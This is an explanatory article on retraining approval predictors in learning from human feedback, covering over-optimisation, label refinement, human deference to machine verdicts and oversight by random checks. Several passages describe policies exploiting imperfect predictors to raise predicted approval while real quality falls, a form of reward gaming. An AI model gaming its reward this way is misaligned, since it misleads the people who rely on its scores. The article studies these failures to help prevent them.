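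1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and marks them.
2. The expert model turns ten of the critiques into a rubric, a set of marking instructions for the predictor. The software produces 20 rubrics this way and keeps the three that best match the expert's marks on 800 other stories.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps against the predictor's marks under these rubrics.
4. The expert marks about 100 new stories to check for over-optimisation. If its marks haven't clearly fallen, the policy trains for another 50 steps. If they have, the loop returns to the first step.

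The other version fine-tunes the predictor, training its weights to reproduce the expert's critiques and marks. The initial batch needs 3,000 to 20,000 marked samples, because starting with a small batch made the predictor worse. Each later round adds half as many again. These predictors were robust enough for the researchers to update them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for the expert's marks to fall.

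| Predictor | Stories: share of available improvement | Plans: share of available improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics each round | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, smallest batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, largest batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

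Rewriting the rubric helped little after the first round in either setting, and for the plans it did no better than leaving the predictor unchanged. The rubric-rewriting version used most of its expert samples to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Sending the expert the cases that looked most informative, such as those where the predictor's marks varied most, worked no better than sending random cases.

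Written feedback made a large difference. When the researchers trained a predictor for the stories on marks alone, with as much data as the largest batches, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. On small batches, critiques worked as well without marks as with them. A mark of 55 shows that a story is mediocre, but not whether the plot or the dialogue is to blame. A critique that identifies a clichéd ending can help the predictor judge other stories with clichéd endings, including ones unlike anything in its training data. This probably explains much of the difference, but the marks-only predictor also produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before giving a mark. Reasoning first may itself make a predictor harder to exploit. The researchers made this comparison only with Qwen3-8B.

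The most direct evidence of what the later rounds added comes from a test in which the researchers trained the original Qwen3-8B separately against each round's predictor. Training against the second- or third-round predictor recovered all of the available improvement, but training against the first, which had seen only the original model's stories, did not. All three predictors agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories. They differed only after several hundred steps of training, when the stories had changed, so a test on the original stories would have shown no benefit from the later rounds.

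The savings may be smaller with human experts, who disagree with one another and get tired. The stand-in was also somewhat noisy, with marks for the same story typically varying by four or five points. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. Recovering all of the improvement also means getting marks from Claude Opus as high as direct training would, and those marks reflect any bad taste it has.

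### Correcting the examples instead of the policy

Before a model learns from approval, developers usually train it to imitate example answers written by people. If the examples contain mistakes, the policy starts out with those mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use people's comparisons to repair the examples instead of training the policy on the comparisons. Each round works as follows:

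1. The software splits the examples into two halves and trains a separate model on each.
2. Each model answers the questions from the half it hasn't seen. (On its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.)
3. A rater compares each new answer with the existing example.
4. If the rater prefers the new answer, it replaces the example, up to a limit of 15% of the examples per round. When there are more candidates, the ones the rater was surest about go first.
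5. The software trains a new model from scratch on the improved examples.

This can work with quite poor raters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 examples are right, the models answer 70% of questions correctly, and raters pick the right answer 70% of the time when only one is right. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to those in the examples, the models give right answers for 280 of the 400 bad examples, and raters accept 196 of them. Raters also let wrong answers replace 54 good examples. Without the limit on replacements, 742 examples would end up right.

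The team compared label refinement with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common technique that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate predictor. Small models stood in for unreliable people, writing the examples and judging the answers for larger models. The tasks were school maths, database queries and following instructions safely. Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size, and DPO did little or no better than imitating the examples.

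DPO failed because of over-optimisation. With unreliable comparisons, the policy needed a strong penalty for moving away from its starting point, but the same penalty stopped it from unlearning the mistakes in the examples. Label refinement avoids this problem because every round starts from scratch. When the comparisons were accurate, DPO worked well if the examples were also accurate, and the examples didn't need refining. If the examples were bad, DPO still improved the model, but refinement improved it more with the same comparisons.

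Performance fell when the software replaced examples without first asking a rater for a comparison. By the arithmetic above, it should have risen slightly, since the models were right more often than the examples. Ye and colleagues suspect model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on their own unfiltered output.

In a test with people, workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers. One worker explained the machine-learning term "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and a rater replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Label refinement and DPO then each received 1,000 quick comparisons in each of two rounds, and label refinement again improved faster and more steadily. Raters replaced fewer examples in the second round, either because the new answers were no longer clearly better or because they were harder to judge in under a minute.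 The team didn't test a loop with a separate, regularly retrained predictor, so the study doesn't show that label refinement beats one.

### Can other models clean the verdicts?

A developer can also try to correct the labels she already has. Yeh and colleagues found that their eight reward models disagreed with many of the human labels in Anthropic's preference data, and they decided what to do with each label by how many models disagreed with it. They reversed the 7% of labels that all eight models rejected, because most of these were plain mistakes. In the harmlessness data, they deleted comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the rater, because both answers were often bad. They kept the rest, including most questions of taste.

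The model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 test prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. With three other training methods, the figure was between 71% and 73%. The share of outright wins was lower, since these figures include ties. The team also reports that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but it tested each model on that model's own dataset. Cleaning a test set removes mistakes that would count against a good predictor, so the model may have improved by much less than 11 points.

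Later evidence on cleaning is mixed. Curation helped the Skywork team's reward model far more than extra uncurated data did. But when Nie and colleagues trained a predictor only on comparisons where three raters agreed, it did no better than one trained on a single rater's verdict for every comparison (70.9% against 71.0%, tested on unanimous verdicts). Filtering by agreement probably helps little if the mistakes are random and there are enough verdicts, because the predictor averages the mistakes out.

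A committee of models is also a poor substitute for a new round. Reward models trained on older chatbots' answers may all overrate the page of headings, and they would then overturn the verdict of the first rater to reject it. It is safer to do as Yeh and colleagues suggest and ask raters to recheck a verdict when every model disagrees with it. They also suggest letting raters say that both answers are bad.

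### Keep the old verdicts, or start again?

After each round, a developer must decide what to do with the old verdicts and whether to continue training the current policy or go back to the original. DeepMind's agents in a simulated playroom are an early example of one combination of these choices. People gave the agents commands such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", which were sent by chat, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The agents first learned by imitating people. Raters then made more than five million marks of progress or failure. From these, the predictor learned to score the situation after a mark of progress above the situation before it, so nobody had to compare two completely different sessions.

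The team also made artificial failures by pairing a recording with someone else's command, to train the predictor on mistakes the agents hadn't made. The first full cycle produced an agent that succeeded in 89% of live sessions, about 93% of the human rate. On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitating agent.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team combined the verdicts from both rounds of tower building and restarted the predictor and the policy from the agent that had only imitated people. This worked, but the paper doesn't compare it with any alternative.

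*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) made the comparison over four rounds of retraining with small language models. In each round, a larger reward model took the place of people and judged answers to 1,000 instructions.

| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Old verdicts | Keep all of them | Best |
| | Sample from all rounds, keeping the total constant | Worse |
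| | Use only the latest | Slightly worse again |
| Policy | Restart from the original | Best |
| | Start partway between the old starting point and the trained policy | Improved steadily but didn't catch up |
| | Continue from the latest | Failed to recover from over-optimisation |
| Predictor | Combine the predictors from all rounds | No clear gain over using the latest, except with larger predictors |

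Keeping every verdict may have worked best mainly because it gave the predictor more data. By the fourth round, the predictor had about four times as many comparisons as with either other option. When the total number of comparisons stayed the same, mixing in old verdicts helped only slightly. A developer with plenty of new verdicts might therefore lose little by dropping the old ones, especially if people's standards have changed since.

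The case for restarting is stronger. A policy that has over-optimised produces less varied results, so it has less to learn from, even with a better predictor. In these experiments, the policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average real score was no better than zero in the third and fourth. But restarting takes more compute, because each round repeats the earlier training, and it isn't always necessary. Ye and Benton's policies continued from one round to the next and still recovered all of the available improvement, probably because Ye and Benton used a much stronger predictor and updated it before over-optimisation did much damage.

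*Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. This team also restarts training each round. It looks for tasks the agent still fails, gathers better demonstrations of them from people and stronger models, and trains a fresh agent from the same early checkpoint. The new agent benefits from the improved data without the side effects of earlier training. The finished agent scored 86.2% on a standard test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 73.3% for the company's general model. The team changed several things in each round, so it's unclear how much the restarts contributed. The signal is also much cleaner than approval, because software checks whether the agent has completed its tasks.

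Old data can stabilise training or hold it back. *SAIL* (2026) describes an image generator that rates its own pictures and mixes some of the original human preferences into every round to stop it drifting towards its own biases. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a method that relied on a fixed set of good answers got worse over repeated rounds, while one that kept drawing new answers from the current model stayed stable over five rounds. These findings are compatible because old preferences still show what people disliked, even though old answers are a poor target once the model can do better.

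### When another round stops paying

The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough forecast. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new predictor for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)). Adding the rounds together gives

real approval gained = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term, β × d × ln k, is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. With the earlier invented values and d = 4.5, the gains are:

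| Rounds | Real approval gained | Added by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | – |
| 2 | 3.04 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 4.68 | 0.40 |

The forecast can't hold for a large number of rounds, because the original formula breaks down over very short distances. But its shape roughly matches the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, where most methods gained little after three rounds. By then the predictor's scores had moved close to real approval, so there were fewer mistakes left to correct. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after four rounds, whatever the team did.

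Retraining may keep helping for longer in live products. It improved Meta's predictor on the newest batch by 15 percentage points in October, 17 in November and 12 in December, with no clear sign of levelling off. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased usage, and one of the largest gains came from the seventh. Wolf and colleagues used a fixed judge and the same source of instructions throughout, while Meta's users kept bringing new conversations and the company kept adding features. In a product like that, much of each round's work is keeping up with continual change. Gains can also resume after a stall. The model that learned from players' reactions in the shape game stalled in its fourth and fifth rounds and then improved again.

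A developer can estimate what a round will add by first collecting a small batch of verdicts on current results and checking how well the existing predictor matches them. If it does almost as well as it did on older results, retraining has little to correct. She should get several verdicts per result for this test, because noise in single verdicts could hide the benefit of a useful round. In Meta's experiment with three raters, training on single verdicts raised a predictor's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on comparisons where all three agreed, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against one rater's verdict.

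But good agreement doesn't guarantee that further training will help. Ye and Benton calculated that, to a first approximation, a training step should raise the expert's marks whenever they correlate positively with the predictor's across attempts at the same task. In practice, this rule usually predicted improvement even while the expert's marks were falling. One likely reason is that policies can collapse suddenly, for example into rambling or incoherent stories. The correlation was useful for choosing between similar predictors, but measuring it accurately took about 1,000 expert marks, and developers still have to check the policy's actual results.

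Another sign is that all the attempts at a task get the same verdict. The Qwen team has its agent try each task eight times, and keeps the task for reinforcement learning only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If the agent succeeds half the time, 99% of tasks give mixed results. At a 90% success rate 57% do, and at 99% only 8% do. Similarly, if raters accept nearly every shortened report, the predictor learns nothing from most of their verdicts, and the developer needs harder commands or more critical raters.

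Raters can also come to agree because they all miss the same fault, such as a miscopied number in a tidy report. Another round of retraining then only reinforces the mistake.

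## What happens when raters see the machine's judgement first?

Raters can learn from the machine if the developer shows them its judgement before they give their own. Suppose everyone who rates a shortened report first sees a note from the approval predictor, such as "85% likely to be approved". If the figure is low, a rater who had missed a deleted table may look again and find the gap, but a rater in a hurry may just agree with the note. Both verdicts go into the data used to retrain the predictor, so it learns partly from its own earlier answers.

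### A simulated control room at CERN

Particle physicists have tried this in simulation. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, people on shift check hundreds of charts to decide whether the detectors are working properly, because data from a faulty detector can ruin an analysis. In 2024 a team based partly at CERN published a proof of concept in which a predictor learns to make these decisions from the shift workers' labels.

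The charts and the shift workers were both artificial. Each chart had 100 bars, whose heights followed one kind of curve when the imaginary detector was healthy and another when it was faulty, plus a little random noise. To produce the workers' labels, the software took the right answer for each of 2,000 charts and flipped it 30% of the time. The predictor trained on these labels and became more accurate than the workers, as expected from the theory of noisy labels.

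The team then let the workers consult the predictor. A simulated worker still began with a judgement that was wrong 30% of the time, but now saw the predictor's answer and its confidence, p, and sometimes switched to that answer:

chance of following the predictor = 0.95 / (1 + e^(−(p − 0.7)/0.02))

Under this formula, workers follow the predictor 7% of the time when it is 65% confident and 88% of the time when it is 75% confident. The predictor trained on each worker's final label, and it beat the 70% baseline even though some of those labels were its own earlier answers. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the project's later results, reports that accuracy was higher when workers could consult the predictor.

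The formula probably explains much of this success. A new predictor usually has low confidence in its answers, so the workers ignore it and supply independent labels. By the time its confidence is high enough for them to follow it, it has learned something from those labels. But the workers would also follow its wrong answers if its confidence in them were high.

To save the workers' time, the team added a second agent, the checker, which receives each chart with the predictor's answer and decides whether to call a person. In a run where the type of chart changed halfway through, it called people mostly at the start and just after the change, when the predictor was making mistakes. The workers' answers in that run were always right, and the 2024 experiments tested noisy labels only without the checker, so they don't show how well it works with people who make mistakes.

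The workers' errors were also the easiest kind to remove, because they were random. The team expects biased errors to be the main obstacle in practice, since ordinary shift workers know less than the few experts on each detector and may all miss the same fault. The checker wouldn't help, because it uses labels containing the same mistake to learn when to call people. The team suggests having the software build a reference chart of what the workers have been accepting as healthy, and having experts inspect it from time to time. An expert can inspect the chart much faster than they could check thousands of labels.

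There has been one small test on real data, using 2,300 cases from the LHCb experiment. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, an agent trained only on artificial charts matched shift workers' labels on 91% of the healthy cases and 75% of the faulty ones. Those labels may contain mistakes, and the test didn't cover what happens when real workers consult the agent.

One member of the team has since worked on a simpler system. In *DINAMO*, Gavrikov, García Pardiñas and Garfagnini (2025) describe a monitor that keeps a running average of charts people have confirmed as good and measures how far each new chart departs from this reference, compared with normal variation. It can accept close matches automatically and send the rest to a person, with the monitor's prediction and a plot of the bars that look wrong. They argue that the complexity of reinforcement learning can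 be a barrier to adoption. They tested the monitor on synthetic data, and LHCb was preparing the simpler of its two versions for use.

The plot gives the shift worker something to check, unlike a bare verdict. But when a worker confirms a faulty chart as good, that chart becomes part of the reference, so a mistake many workers share can still gradually change what the monitor accepts.

### When does copying improve the labels?

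Let h be the share of cases that raters get right alone, m the share that the machine gets right, and c the share of cases where raters simply copy the machine. If copying is equally likely on every case,

label accuracy = (1 − c) × h + c × m

agreement with the machine = (1 − c) × agreement without copying + c

Suppose raters are right 70% of the time when they work alone, and copy the machine's judgement half the time when they see it first. The table compares a good machine with a poor one, assuming that raters' own errors are unrelated to the machine's.

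| | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy without copying | 70% | 70% |
| Label accuracy with copying | 80% | 65% |
| Agreement without copying | 66% | 54% |
| Agreement with copying | 83% | 77% |

Copying the machine improves the labels only if the machine is more accurate than the raters, but agreement between raters rises either way. If a developer started showing raters the poor machine's answers, agreement would rise by 23 points while the labels got worse.

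Raters can do better by copying the machine only when it is confident. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time when it is confident and 50% of the time when it isn't, with half the cases of each kind, while raters are right 70% of the time on both kinds. The machine is right 65% of the time overall, which is worse than the raters. But if they copy it only when it is confident, their labels are right 75% of the time. This relies on the machine's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

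Copying even a good machine is a serious problem, because it can prevent retraining from correcting the machine's remaining mistakes. Suppose the machine that is right 90% of the time is wrong the other 10% because it always approves reports that have lost their footnotes. Raters working alone would reject 70% of these reports, so a predictor retrained on their pooled verdicts would learn to reject them. If the raters copy the machine half the time, they reject only 35%. Most of the labels are then "approve", so retraining teaches the machine the same mistake again.

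The independent labels would train a better predictor than the copied ones, even though they are right only 70% of the time and the copied ones 80%. With enough data and random errors, a predictor trained on the pooled independent labels would be right every time, while one trained on the pooled copied labels would be right 90% of the time. If raters are right 70% of the time on their own, the machine's mistake becomes the majority label once they copy more than about 29% of the time, because at that rate the share of correct labels is (1 − 0.29) × 0.7, or about one half.

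### How a small bias grows

People usually share some bias, and a machine trained on their labels can enlarge it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

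To test whether noise in the labels caused this, the researchers trained the network on other sets of labels. The lean in this table is how far "more sad" exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Training labels | Labels that were right | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels with a slight lean | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
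| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

When the faces don't help a network predict the label, its best guess is whichever label is more common. If the labels are random and 53% of them are "more sad", it predicts "more sad" every time. So the same pooling that removes random errors can turn a slight shared bias into a strong one where the evidence is weak. If raters can't easily tell whether a shortened report has kept the main point, and lean slightly towards approving tidy pages, the predictor may approve nearly all the tidy ones.

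The biased network then changed how other people judged the faces. A new group of 50 people first judged sets of faces alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". They then judged 300 more sets, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to switch. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. If people are right 63% of the time, they only have to copy a machine's mistakes about 21% of the time for those mistakes to become the majority label.

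Asking raters to answer before they see the machine's answer stops them from copying it on that case, but not from picking up its tendencies over many cases. In this experiment, everyone in the group answered first, and their first answers still drifted towards the network's, with "more sad" rising from 51% of them in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Asking raters to answer first is still worth doing, because the developer can train on the first answers and record who switched.

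People deferred much less to one another. When another group saw other people's answers instead of the network's, they switched in 11% of disagreements, and their first answers didn't drift. The label "AI" accounted for much of this difference. People who saw human answers described as an AI's switched 32% of the time, and people who saw the network's answers described as a person's switched 17% of the time. The researchers didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing with each round.

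An accurate program can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, working in turn with an accurate program, a noisy one and a biased one that guessed about 25 points too high. They gave their own estimate and chose how much weight to give the program's before seeing it. Their average error fell from 15.0 points when working alone to 13.5 with the accurate program. With the biased program, their estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 when working alone. The noisy program made no clear difference to their error or their bias.

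People couldn't have copied an answer they hadn't seen, so those who worked with the accurate program had really become better at the task. This is the best evidence here that people can learn from machines. But people weren't very good at telling good influence from bad. They said the accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured effects of about the same size.

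Someone rating a report has more than half a second and can check it against the original, so their ratings should drift less. But raters may not take the time to check.

### Can trained reviewers reject a false alarm?

Duolingo tested this with the people who review its online English exam, whose results can affect university places and visas. Software checks for "copy-typing", a rhythm of keystrokes that suggests the test taker is copying a text instead of composing one. When the software raises an alert, a trained reviewer watches the recording and decides whether to uphold the alert.

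Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake alerts to 170 past sessions in which neither the software nor the reviewers had found cheating, then mixed these sessions into the reviewers' normal work. The reviewers rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. In a talk, *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Ortmann Lee (2026) adds that reviewers consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy checks. If the machine is right in most of the cases these checks cover, a reviewer who always agrees with it will also score well, so the checks may reveal little about deference.

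The old guidelines made it easy to agree with the machine because they listed irregular typing, which was what had triggered the alerts, as evidence for upholding an alert. The company removed irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an outside source such as notes, and told reviewers not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second test, with another 170 sessions, reviewers rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

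Under the new guidelines, reviewers also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9% under the old ones. They may have let more cheats through, or they may have rejected more false alarms. The second explanation would produce exactly these rates if 18% of the genuine alerts were false alarms, and reviewers rejected those as often as the fake alerts and upheld the rest. Belzak and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, because nobody knew which of those test takers had cheated.

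The two tests were five months apart and used different sessions, so something other than the guidelines may explain part of the improvement. The software had found nothing suspicious in the sessions with fake alerts, so those alerts may also have been easier to reject than real false alarms, which come from people whose typing did look odd.

The reviewers' deference also depended on who was taking the test.

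| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, old guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Each figure is based on only 15 to 30 test takers, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. But errors like these don't cancel out. If Duolingo retrained its detector on such verdicts, and keystrokes were even partly related to nationality, the detector could learn to flag Chinese and Indian test takers more than others.

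Ortmann Lee describes another way that a reasonable verdict can become a bad label. The exam's software also looks for headphones. If it flags a hearing aid and the reviewer can only answer "violation" or "no violation", she will rightly choose "no violation". Training the detector on that answer teaches it that there was nothing in the person's ear. The remedy is to ask separately whether the software identified the object correctly and whether the test taker broke a rule. Similarly, a rater of reports could say whether the predictor was right that a table is missing, and then whether the report needs one.

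### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Whether a machine's help improves judgement depends partly on how well people judge without it. Ortmann Lee cites a study from the Wharton business school in which people could consult an AI assistant while answering reasoning questions. Compared with working alone, they were right about 25 percentage points more often when the assistant was right and 15 points less often when it was wrong. At those rates, the assistant raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time. That threshold is low, probably because the test used trick questions that many people get wrong unaided.

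The same assistant would do badly in a training loop, because people who consulted it when it was wrong accepted its answer about 80% of the time. If a developer used their answers as labels, the labels would mark about four in five of the assistant's mistakes on those questions as correct.

Showing raters a critique seems safer than showing them a verdict, because a critique points to a specific fault that they can check. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people who reviewed ChatGPT's code with a model's critiques did better than unaided reviewers 60% of the time. The aided reviewers also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone, so they weren't accepting everything it wrote.

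DeepMind later compared different ways for an assistant to help people fact-check AI-written answers. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but were better at judging when to trust it when they saw only the search results and the evidence it had found. This fits the Duolingo result, where reviewers rejected more fake alerts once they had to find their own evidence. In the office example, the developer would do better to highlight the rows where the short report and the original disagree than to show raters "85% likely to be approved".

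Evidence can mislead too, because the machine selects what to show. If the software highlights three wrong numbers, a rater may correct those and miss a fourth that the software didn't highlight. She would probably have missed it without help too, but now she may think the numbers have already been checked.

### Blind ratings and random checks

A developer can measure copying by hiding the machine's judgement from some raters, chosen at random. Take the poor machine from the table above. Raters who see its answers agree with it 77% of the time, and those who don't agree with it 54% of the time. The share of copying is then

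c = (0.77 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.5

The developer can also use the blind ratings to estimate the machine's accuracy. If the developer knows that raters are wrong 30% of the time, at random, the correction for noisy test labels gives an accuracy of (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 60%. The same correction gives an impossible 118% when applied to ratings from people who saw the machine's answers. A less extreme case might give a figure like 95%, which the developer could mistake for the machine's true accuracy.

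About 1,000 blind ratings are enough to measure agreement to within roughly three percentage points. Blind ratings are also better training data where the machine consistently makes the same mistake. On the reports with missing footnotes, 70% of the blind verdicts would be right, compared with 35% of the verdicts from raters who saw the machine's answer. The developer therefore needs to record which raters saw that answer, and could then train on the blind ratings alone or give them more weight.

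The blind raters should include people who haven't worked with the machine. Those who have may bring its bias with them, as Glickman and Sharot found with first answers. To reveal a bias that newcomers also share, the developer needs a better standard, such as reports an accountant has checked line by line. She can also plant wrong machine verdicts among the normal ones, as Duolingo did, to see how often raters object, but she would have to keep the resulting labels out of the training data.

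Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, has proposed a system that relies on random checks for nearly all its oversight. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a person on each decision with a very small probability, say 0.001%. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. Because the checks are unpredictable, the system has to make a serious prediction every time.

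Because people answer so few questions, they can spend hours on each one or discuss it as a group. Their answers are used to test and train the predictor, so they can arrive long after the system has acted. The goal is to predict what people would say after careful thought, whereas most approval data come from quick verdicts. People also don't need to see the machine's answer, so the design doesn't encourage them to copy it.

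Christiano argues against reducing the checks to zero because people who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and because the predictor needs examples to learn from. The better it already is at modelling people, the fewer examples it needs. A strong predictor can use the remark "Please be careful with those boxes" to predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak one may need regular answers from people, although many similar systems can share those answers. To test whether the machine is ready, Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate over them at length, and comparing how well the machine and a person deciding on the spot predict their conclusions.

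The proposal works best for common decisions. If a system consults people on 0.001% of its decisions, they check about ten in a million, which is far too few to measure its accuracy. Even 1,000 random checks have a 37% chance of missing a type of mistake that occurs once in 1,000 decisions. The checker in the CERN simulation can find unusual cases quickly if they make the predictor unsure, but it doesn't call anyone when the predictor is confident and wrong. A developer could use both methods, sending doubtful cases to people as they arise along with a random sample of the rest.

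## How do people change their commands to suit the machine, and at what price?

People who give commands also learn from the machine, and they change their commands because of what they have seen it do. This is called human adaptation. After a few bad results, the manager discovers that the office assistant deletes the sales figures unless she tells it to keep them, so she starts typing "Shorten this to one page and keep the figures". She also discovers that it merges reports badly, so she goes back to doing that work herself. Both habits raise the assistant's success rate, although the assistant itself has not changed. Mentioning the figures makes her commands clearer, but merging reports herself hides a weakness from the developer, who no longer sees any requests to merge them.

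A developer who retrains the assistant every month therefore can't attribute all of its improvement to the training. To find out how much came from the users, she can run a control deployment, giving the original model to current users and measuring how well it does.

### Eleven rounds of a card game

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Alane Suhr and Yoav Artzi had people play a game called CerealBar with a software agent. The two move around a 3D landscape and collect sets of three cards. The person plans the moves and types commands, such as to fetch a card beside a pond, and the agent tries to carry them out.

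The person could press an approval or disapproval button at any time while the agent moved. A third button stopped a command that was going badly, which counted as disapproval. The software matched each press to what the agent had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time. People gave feedback on only 63% of the agent's actions. When an action had no feedback, the software usually copied it from a later action, up to eight steps ahead, which raised the share of actions with feedback to 82%. A check of 100 commands suggested that about 7% of the resulting labels were wrong.

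The first agent learned from 8,790 commands in games between people. After each round, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch on all the data so far. Over eleven rounds they collected 3,368 games and 46,573 commands. Paid workers judged a sample of 800 commands per round, and the share that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 sets per game. Progress slowed after the sixth round.

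The players came from a pool of 108 workers who could return round after round, so they had time to improve too. After the last round, the researchers ran a control deployment of 571 games. The software paired each player at random with the original agent or the final one, without telling them which. The final agent carried out 83.6% of commands correctly, and the original agent 70.4%, up from 66.7% at first. The original agent hadn't changed, so its 3.7-point gain came from the people. That is about a fifth of the full 16.9-point rise from 66.7% to 83.6%.

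The estimate is rough because the workers judged only 400 commands for each agent in the control deployment. Given the margins of error Suhr and Artzi report, the 3.7 points could be two or three points too high or too low, so the people's share could be anywhere from under a tenth to over a third.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran several versions of the agent side by side for five rounds. They trained one version only on approval and discarded the disapproval. By the fourth round, it carried out 76.8% of commands correctly, compared with 81.0% for the version trained on both. Players also approved of it less often and stopped more of its attempts.

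In the shape game described earlier, by contrast, Chen and colleagues got their best results from positive feedback alone. This may be because the game has so many possible selections that ruling one out helps little. The CerealBar agent has only five actions at each step (move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stop), so learning that one was wrong removes a fifth of the options.

Another version started with about a quarter of the usual training data and improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, so a developer can start with a weak agent. But the first users of a weak agent put up with a lot of failures so that later users get a better one. Players rated only 2% of their first-round games with this version positively.

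### Two games where experience hardly helped

*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) had already used the same game with the roles reversed. The machine planned the moves and wrote the commands, and people followed them. Over 14 rounds, the share of commands that led people to do what the machine had planned rose from about 45% to 79%. The original model, brought back in the last round, did almost exactly as well as it had at the start, which suggests that people's experience had little effect. The control deployment in the shape game also showed little effect of experience.

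| Experiment | What people decided | Original model, first round | Original model, last round | Final model | People's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerealBar, people give commands | The task and the wording | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 22% |
| CerealBar, people follow commands | Neither | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% | 1% |
| Shape game | The wording | 31% | 33% | 82% | 4% |

People gain the most from experience when they have the most control over the commands. In the first experiment, players could word a command more carefully or choose an easier one, but Kojima's players could do neither. If the machine generated an instruction to pick up a yellow card when the target was orange, they would get it wrong however long they had been playing.

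Players in the shape game could change only their descriptions. In the first three rounds, their messages became shorter and they used fewer different words. They also asked the model less often to deselect everything and start again. These changes didn't help the original model much, perhaps because it was too poor at recognising abstract shapes to benefit from a better description. People usually shorten their descriptions as they get used to a task, because it saves effort, so a change in wording doesn't mean they have learned what the machine needs.

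### Half of the gain from a better image model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a very different figure in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had at least ten attempts, and the best fifth won a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had.

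People with the newer model got closer to the target. Their commands were also 24% longer, and the gap widened as they went on. The extra words contained about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives as the rest, so people were probably adding detail rather than padding.

The researchers ran the commands written for each model through both models to separate the effect of the model from that of the wording. The table shows how much closer the pictures came to the target, on a measure of similarity, than those the older model made from commands written for it.

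| | Run on the older model | Run on the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Commands written for the older model | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Commands written for the newer model | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The newer model improved results with the old commands by 0.0084, which is 51% of the total gain. Changing the commands added nearly all the rest. But the new commands brought no clear benefit on the older model, because it couldn't use the extra detail.

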